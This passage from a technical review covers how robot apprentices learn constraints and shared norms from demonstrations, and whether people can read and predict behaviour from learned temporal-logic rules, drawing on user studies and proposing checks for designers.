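Kim and colleagues also give the constraint a separate multiplier in each task, so their method differs from IRL on the pooled recordings. Suppose a short cut through a closed ward saves 2 in one task and 20 in another, and the demonstrator never takes it. A single penalty of 5 explains the first task but not the second. A penalty of 25 explains both, but not a third task where the short cut saves 30. With multipliers of 3, 21 and 31, the same constraint against entering the ward explains all three.

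They also work out when the demonstrations determine the constraint up to its scale. With |S| states and |A| actions, they need |S| × |A| different expert policies, none of which is a mixture of the others, and each must give up some reward to respect the constraint. The vacuum cleaner, with 77 states and five actions, would need 385 policies. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as a distraction in realistic problems, and aim instead for a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and breaks the true constraint only slightly more often. Two constraints that differ only where no demonstrator went will then look equally good, which matters if the apprentice reports its rules to people.

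*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops the assumption that the apprentice knows the rewards. Its method, CoCoRL, relies on the fact that mixtures of safe policies are safe. If one demonstrated policy spends 2% of its time in a risky area and another spends 4%, an apprentice that tosses a coin to choose between them spends 3% on average. If both policies are within the limit, so is the mixture, whatever the limit is. CoCoRL treats all such mixtures as safe and everything else as unsafe, so it does not require the demonstrators' rewards.

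One test used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The demonstrators had different rewards but the same constraints. When the apprentice moved to a new task, a penalty learned by IRL led to substantially more violations, probably because its size no longer suited the new reward. CoCoRL remained safe and performed well.

Kim and colleagues point out that an apprentice limited to mixtures of what it has seen can only replay old behaviour, and may do very badly at a task that no demonstrator attempted. CoCoRL also does not identify which constraint the demonstrators were following, so it leaves open whether a rule or a reward explains their behaviour.

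Another approach, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), separates the part of the learned reward that belongs to the constraint, so that an apprentice can transfer only that part to a new setting. In one example, a robot learns to keep a certain distance from a wall while following it, then does the same along a wall of a different shape.

### Shared norms and individual desires

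An apprentice can also watch several demonstrators, each with their own goals, instead of one demonstrator with several goals. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) builds on the idea that people in a community mostly follow the same norms while pursuing their own interests. If several of them act against their interests in the same way, a shared norm is a likely reason.

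In their model, an agent's total reward for a step is its individual reward minus the expected penalty for violating norms, averaged over its beliefs about which norms are in force. To learn the norms, the agent computes how valuable each action would be to the other agents if a candidate norm held, and assumes that they take more valuable actions more often. It then raises its belief in the norms that make the observed actions more probable.

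The experiment took place in a simulated orchard where agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as an obligation for agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps when it is more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent watched and took part for 300 steps, starting with a low belief in each of 68 possible norms. The researchers ran every condition 13 times.

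| Norms in force | Share of the true norms that the learner accepted | Share of the accepted norms that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

With five norms in force, the learner thus accepted roughly 13 norms, of which about four were real. It assigned a probability of at least 95% to every norm it accepted, including the false ones.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main reasons. First, the agents never broke some norms because the situations those norms cover never arose. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden above that level. Second, the learner updates its belief in each norm as if that norm were the only one. A rule that applies above 30% pollution overlaps with one that applies above 40%, so the same observation can raise the learner's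 belief in both. A learner that compared whole sets of norms would find that one makes the other unnecessary.

The learner also missed a real norm, that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do this, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this norm was only 0.4. The learner could not distinguish a norm that people try and fail to follow from one that does not exist. The state-based score had the same difficulty in SlimChance.

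The model can separate norms from desires only because the desires are given. The learner needs the others' rewards to calculate which actions would be valuable to them, and it updates only its beliefs about norms. If it were wrong about how much the others like apples, it could mistake indifference for a norm against eating too many.

### A test by removal

Together, these results suggest a procedure, sketched below, for checking an apprentice that has learned both rules and a reward. It needs recordings from several tasks or a demonstrator willing to do more tasks.

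1. Before fitting anything, set aside the recordings of at least one goal and one layout.
2. Remove one rule and refit the reward to the remaining recordings. If the refitted reward explains them as well as before, they do not support the rule.
3. Put the rule back, remove the reward, and let the apprentice choose at random among the actions that the rules permit. If its predictions are as good as before, the reward is doing nothing.
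4. Change the goal but keep the rules and the layout, and predict what the demonstrator will do.
5. Change the layout but keep the rules and the goal, and predict again.
6. Compare the predictions of all the versions with what the demonstrator does in the recordings set aside.

Refitting in step 2 is essential. Without it, removing any rule would make the predictions worse, because the reward was fitted to work alongside that rule. The builder should also compare the refitted reward with any measured costs, as with the door.

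Suppose the robot at the fork gets a reward of −1 for each step, and crossing the blue tile saves two steps. With the changed goal, the delivery is urgent and the reward is −2 per step. With the changed layout, the detour is five steps longer instead of two. In both cases, the robot has not yet visited green.

| Explanation | Before green | After green | Urgent goal | Longer detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
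| Penalty of 3 on blue, cost per step | Detour | Detour | Cross | Cross |
| Penalty of 3 on blue before green, cost per step | Detour | Cross | Cross | Cross |
| Hard rule, cost per step | Detour | Cross | Detour | Detour |
| Hard rule, no reward | Any route without blue | Any route | Any route without blue | Any route without blue |

The demonstrator's behaviour in the first two columns rules out the first explanation, and the robot's tendency to take short routes counts against the last. The middle two predict the same behaviour in the original setting, so only the changes can distinguish them. The ILCL experiments test only part of this, because their unseen settings changed the layout but not the task.

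If the demonstrator still takes the detour when the delivery is urgent, the penalty of 3 is wrong, but a penalty of 6 would fit. As with the weight ranges, each such test only raises the lowest penalty consistent with the behaviour. If the demonstrator crosses, the rule was soft, and it can be written as a weighted norm or as a reward with memory, whichever is more convenient.

The predictions in the table are all or nothing, but people are less consistent, so a builder would compare probabilities. Suppose the version with the rule gives a 90% probability to each of eight choices the demonstrator makes in the held-out recordings, and the refitted version without the rule gives each of them 50%. The eight choices together are then about 110 times as probable under the version with the rule. If the ratio is close to 1, the new settings did not distinguish the two explanations. Collecting demonstrations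 takes less effort if the builder first works out where the versions disagree and asks for demonstrations only there.

The procedure can still mislead when rules overlap. If the apprentice has learned both a rule for pollution above 30% and one for pollution above 40%, removing either may change little, because the other covers most of the same cases. Each would look unnecessary, although removing both would make the predictions much worse. The builder has to remove overlapping rules together as well as one at a time, and with twenty rules there are already 190 pairs to try.

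## Checking that the rules stay readable as tasks grow

A rule that passes the removal test must also be understandable to people. Arnold and colleagues wanted explicit norms so that the shop's owner could find a bad rule and delete it, which only works if the owner understands the rules. "Readable" can mean that a formula is short, that a person can state its meaning correctly, or that a person can use it to predict what the robot will do.

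A formula can have one of these properties without the others. G F *roomClean* and F G *roomClean* are equally short, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge what the robot must do. A reader who correctly explains the first as "the room is clean again and again" still can't predict whether the robot will vacuum now or in an hour, because the formula allows both.

The search methods optimise only the first property. Kasenberg and Scheutz, Roy and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues all count symbols or limit length, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* looks for a minimal formula because shorter ones are generally easier to interpret. None of these methods checks whether anyone understands the resulting formula.

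### What people get wrong when they read formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people know what LTL formulas mean. The work began after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The formulas were short, and most were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

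| Share of wrong answers | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row matters more for an apprentice, since an apprentice's users mostly read formulas. An error rate of 15% to 24% is high for such short formulas, especially as the students had just taken lectures on LTL and the researchers all had some experience with it. But the participants had no software to check their answers, and all the students took the same course at one university.

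About half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 in the second misread "until" as "weak until", which would allow the corridor robot to wait outside forever.

Some participants also wrote formulas that allowed too much. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", several wrote F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*). This formula also accepts a light that flashes five times and then stays off, because F ("eventually") can refer to the last flash. Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake in a recent robotics paper.

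### Can people predict behaviour from a specification?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the third property in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They gave 62 adults 30 problems each. Each problem paired the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They received a small payment for each correct answer.

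Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Since half of the specifications were valid, a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a safety check is supposed to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

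Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the specification, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, also made no significant difference, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on longer ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. However, the 13 most experienced participants were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong.

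In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. The 55 participants judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols each, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" or "invalid". One group answered directly. The other two first had to draw three winning trajectories to answer "valid", or one losing trajectory to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program also checked whether the trajectories obeyed the specification.

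| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% |
| Draw trajectories | 66% |
| Draw trajectories, with a program checking them | 67% |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. The scoring may also have hidden some benefit in the third group, because its members could give up on a question after three failed attempts and guess, and the researchers counted those guesses as wrong.

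The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly better than the earlier 45%, because a question with two possible answers is easier to guess than one with three. The questions in both experiments were also harder than those most users need to answer. To decide whether every permitted plan wins, a person has to search for a counterexample, while a user of the corridor robot might only want to know whether it will come in at noon. The participants had little experience of the game, whereas people who work beside a robot every day learn how it behaves.

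Still, given these studies, the burden of proof is on those who claim that formulas are readable. Siu and colleagues collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims for temporal logic, and none of the claims had been tested on anyone other than the authors. The experiments on the apprentices in the earlier sections also leave this untested, since they compare formulas or policies without having anyone read the output.

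### ILCL's formulas beside the true ones

ILCL, which learns a formula to go with a known reward, is a useful case because Cho and colleagues print some of its learned formulas beside the true ones. In the table, *offRed* and *offBlue* mean the agent is far enough from the nearest red or blue region, and each of the other propositions means it has reached a region of the colour it names.

| Task | True rule | Learned rule |
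|---|---|---|
| Areas to avoid | G *offRed* ∧ (*offBlue* U *green*) | (G *offRed* ∧ *offBlue*) U *green* |
| Regions in order | F(*red* ∧ F(*green* ∧ F *blue*)) | ((F *blue*) U *green*) U *red* |

The learned and true rules for the first task differ only in the position of a bracket, and they are equivalent if the agent does not start at green. In that case, the learned rule requires the agent to reach green later and everything inside the bracket to hold at each step before that. G *offRed* must therefore hold at the first step, which means that the agent never touches red, and *offBlue* must hold until the agent reaches green.

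The learned rule and the true rule differ only when the agent is at green from the first step. In that case, the "until" in the learned rule is satisfied immediately, so nothing in the bracket has to hold. The agent can then drive into red any number of times, which the true rule forbids.

The distances in the learned rule also differ slightly from the true ones. The agent must stay 0.205 away from red instead of 0.2, and 0.267 away from blue instead of 0.25, so both limits are stricter than the true ones. But the learned rule counts green as reached at a distance of 0.081 instead of 0.08. The 1.3% of trajectories that obey the learned rule but break the true one must therefore either start at green or come within 0.081 of it, but not within 0.08, before they approach blue.

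A reader could easily miss the moved bracket and could also misread what "always" covers. If it covered both halves of the bracket, the agent could never touch blue either, even after reaching green. Greenman and colleagues found that some participants made similar mistakes, writing (x U y) ∧ F z instead of the correct x U (y ∧ F z).

The learned rule for the second task is harder to follow, because the regions appear in reverse order. Read from left to right, it seems to say "blue until green until red", but in most cases it requires red, then green, then blue. The exceptions show up when the two rules are checked against short trajectories:

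| Regions the agent is in, step by step | True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| none, red, green, blue | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| none, red, blue, none, green | Broken | Broken |
| none, red, blue, green | Broken | Obeyed |
| red, then none for the rest of the episode | Broken | Obeyed |

In the third row, the agent visits blue one step before green, an order the learned rule allows. In the last row, the agent starts at red, so the outer "until" is satisfied at once and the agent never has to visit green or blue.

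These gaps probably explain why 18.5% of the trajectories that obey the learned rule break the true one. Cho and colleagues also report that trajectories fall short of the true rule by 0.035, averaged over all of them. Taken at face value, that is about 0.19 per violation. The distances in the two rules differ by only 0.001, so most violating trajectories must miss a region by a wide margin.

ILCL's length penalty does not help avoid either problem. In the first task, both rules have six parts, counting operators and propositions, so they receive the same penalty. In the second, the true rule has eight parts and the learned one has six. The penalty is proportional to the square of the number of parts beyond two, so it is 36 units for the true rule and 16 for the learned one. The search therefore favors the learned rule, which is harder to read and less accurate. In CleaningWorld, a shorter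 formula also displaced the true one, though it was easy to read.

The rule for putting a peg in a hole shows another difficulty. The learned version requires the peg to tilt at some moment by between 34.68° and 39.44°, and it also sets conditions on contact. The true rule has a nearly identical lower limit on tilt but no upper limit. Someone who had only the learned rule could not tell whether 39.44° was a safety limit or an accident of the 100 demonstrations.

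### How fast the problem grows

Each new norm adds a few symbols to the list that a person reads, but it multiplies the number of situations that a planner has to consider. On the nine-cell grid from the section on weights, with norms that each need a three-state automaton, the upper limits are as follows:

| Norms | Product states | Sets of norms to suspend at each step | Pairs of norms that could conflict |
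|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,187 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 × 3¹⁰ = 531,441 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 45 |
| 20 | about 31 billion | 1,048,576 | 190 |

With ten norms, four actions and four possible outcomes per action, one direct pass of the cost update would compare about 8.7 billion options. Many product states may be unreachable, so a careful program could do less work, but the number of sets of norms would still double with each new norm.

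Ten norms of five symbols each total 50 symbols and fit on a few lines. But to predict what the robot does when it cannot obey them all, a reader must also consider the weights. For the cleaning robot that interrupted a phone call, this meant comparing the discounted penalties of two options. Few people would do that in their heads, even if they understood each norm.

The search for formulas grows in a different way. For a state described by k numbers, ILCL starts from 2k basic statements, because each number can be above or below a threshold. Applying "next", "always" or "eventually" to each gives 6k formulas, and joining each ordered pair with "until" or "release" gives another 8k². ("Release" requires one condition to hold up to and including the moment when another becomes true, or forever if it never does.)

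| Task | Numbers in the state | Simple formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 9 | 702 |
| Navigation | 10 | 860 |
| Peg in a hole | 22 | 4,004 |
| A robot with 100 sensor readings | 100 | 80,600 |

These are only the starting points. Cho and colleagues reduce the load by using only some of the numbers, so somebody has to guess which ones matter to the demonstrator.

Longer formulas are a bigger problem. When Roy and Huang raised their size limit by one, their list of candidates grew about sixfold. By their measure, the caregiving robot's consent rule has a size of about 14. If the list kept growing at that rate, it would contain hundreds of billions of formulas before it included the consent rule.

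Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold, which implies that no learner, whatever its computing power, can be sure of eventually identifying the right LTL formula from acceptable examples alone. Suppose a delivery robot may have an unknown limit on its daily trips, or no limit. If the learner always guesses that the limit is the largest number of trips it has seen in a day, it will never settle on an answer when there is no limit. If it switches to "no limit" after seeing days with up to seven trips, it will be wrong when the limit is seven, and no acceptable day will correct it.

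An unacceptable example, such as a day with eight trips, would show which rule is correct. Roy and Huang's program uses queries about such examples, so under their assumptions they can prove that it finds the target. Demonstrations contain no unacceptable examples, so a learner has to rely on assumptions, such as a length limit or a demonstrator who avoids unnecessary costs.

### What a reader of the formula does not see

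A formula is only as clear as its propositions. In the peg task, "contact" means that the distance between the peg and the hole is below 0.0072. On the real robot, a camera estimated the peg's position from printed markers, so a user who reads "keep the peg in contact with the hole" relies on that estimate as well as on the rule.

The gap is wider when a neural network supplies the labels. Suppose a network that detects open doors has learned to respond to light coming through the doorway. It would report an open door to a dark room as closed. The rule ¬*inside* U *doorOpen* would look the same, but the robot would wait outside an open door.

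Labelling errors also affect which rules the apprentice learns. Suppose a detector wrongly labels a person as too close in 1% of steps, with independent errors, while the demonstrator always keeps its distance. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With three such demonstrations, the chance that none contains an error is about 5%. A learner that accepts only rules satisfied by every demonstration would then usually reject the correct rule.

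The reward can also determine much of the behaviour. In the wiping task, the learned formula requires the robot to press with a force above about 1.66 between two points and to avoid contact elsewhere, but it sets no upper limit on the force. The reward gives 2 for each step in contact and subtracts 0.2 times the square of the force. On its own, this reward is highest for the lightest possible touch, at almost 2 per step. It falls to about 1.45 at a force of 1.66 and is negative above about 3.2. A reader therefore needs both the formula's minimum force and the reward's penalty on force to predict how hard the robot presses.

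This reward is short enough to read. If it were a neural network, the formula could still be clear, but most of the robot's choices could come from a reward that nobody could inspect.

A formula can also leave out the reason for a rule. In *Understanding the Spirit of a Norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) point out that a rigid reading often misses the spirit of a norm. If the corridor rule exists to protect the occupants' privacy, the robot should not enter through a door that a draught has blown open, but the formula permits it to. The formula also requires the robot to wait for the door to open when someone inside has fallen and is calling for help. Demonstrations rarely include such cases, so a person may understand the rule and predict the robot's behaviour correctly, yet still find that behaviour wrong.

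### Checks for a designer

The most useful direct test of these properties is a prediction quiz, in which people who did not build the system read the rules and say what the robot will do in new situations. Hurley and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour is the kind of interpretability that validation requires. The quiz should have a comparison group that sees the demonstrations but not the rules, since people may predict a robot's behaviour well just from watching it. If the robot has also learned a reward, another group could see both the rules and the reward.

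The quiz also needs enough questions. Someone who guesses between two answers has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only about a 4% chance of getting at least 26 out of 40. Half the questions should be about situations where the rules permit something bad, and the designer should score these separately, because an average can hide a tendency to approve everything. Participants' confidence is a poor substitute for their scores, as the experienced group in Siu and colleagues' study showed.

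Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a particular one is, to avoid the bias towards approval. They also suggest showing example behaviour beside each specification. For people who are not experts, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline. The timeline might help, but indented English text might also have been expected to help, and it made no significant difference in the capture-the-flag study. A designer should test the timeline with the same quiz before relying on it.

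A limit on length is easy to enforce and prevents some overfitting, but the human studies don't point to a particular number of symbols. A designer could set the limit by allowing longer rules until scores on the quiz start to fall. It also makes sense to limit the number of nested operators and accept a slightly longer formula if people understand it better. In ILCL's second task, this would mean replacing the reversed "until" clauses with the longer chain of "eventually" clauses, which lists the regions in the order of the visits. Because the two formulas differ in a few cases, the designer would have to decide which behaviour is right.

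Software can find such cases. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) describes a free online tool that compares two LTL formulas and returns sequences on which they disagree, if there are any. The designer can write a second formula that expresses what the learned one seems to mean, then compare the two. For ILCL's first task, this comparison would find a disagreement on a trajectory that starts at green and then enters red. A colleague who knows the task can then say whether that trajectory is acceptable, even without knowing any logic.

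When nobody has a second formula in mind, people can judge a sample of trajectories instead. If a formula is wrong on more than 1% of trajectories, the chance that it judges 300 random ones correctly is less than 5%. This guarantee covers only the kind of trajectories sampled, so if no sampled episode starts at green, the faulty rule from the first task will pass.

Designers should also measure how much of the behaviour the rules settle. At each step of some test runs, they can count the available actions and the actions that the rules permit, and compute

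1 − log(permitted actions) / log(available actions).

This measure is 1 at a step where the rules leave a single action and 0 where they exclude nothing. If a robot has five actions and the rules exclude one at every step, the average is about 14%. If the rules leave only "wait" on 20 of 1,000 steps and exclude nothing on the others, the average is 2%.

A low share may be fine, because those 20 steps may be the ones that people care about most. But users can't expect to know from the rules what the robot will do the rest of the time. A share close to 100% suggests that the rules encode the goal, like the earlier rule that the robot must always be inside a room one step after its door opens.

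Two additions to the quiz would test the robot's perception and whether its rules serve their purpose. If the questions use camera footage instead of lists of true propositions, people will answer according to what they see, and a faulty door detector will show up as a wrong prediction. Participants can also say what the robot should do in each situation, separately from what it will do. If most of them predict that the robot will wait outside while somebody calls for help, but say it should go in, they have understood the rule and the rule needs an exception.
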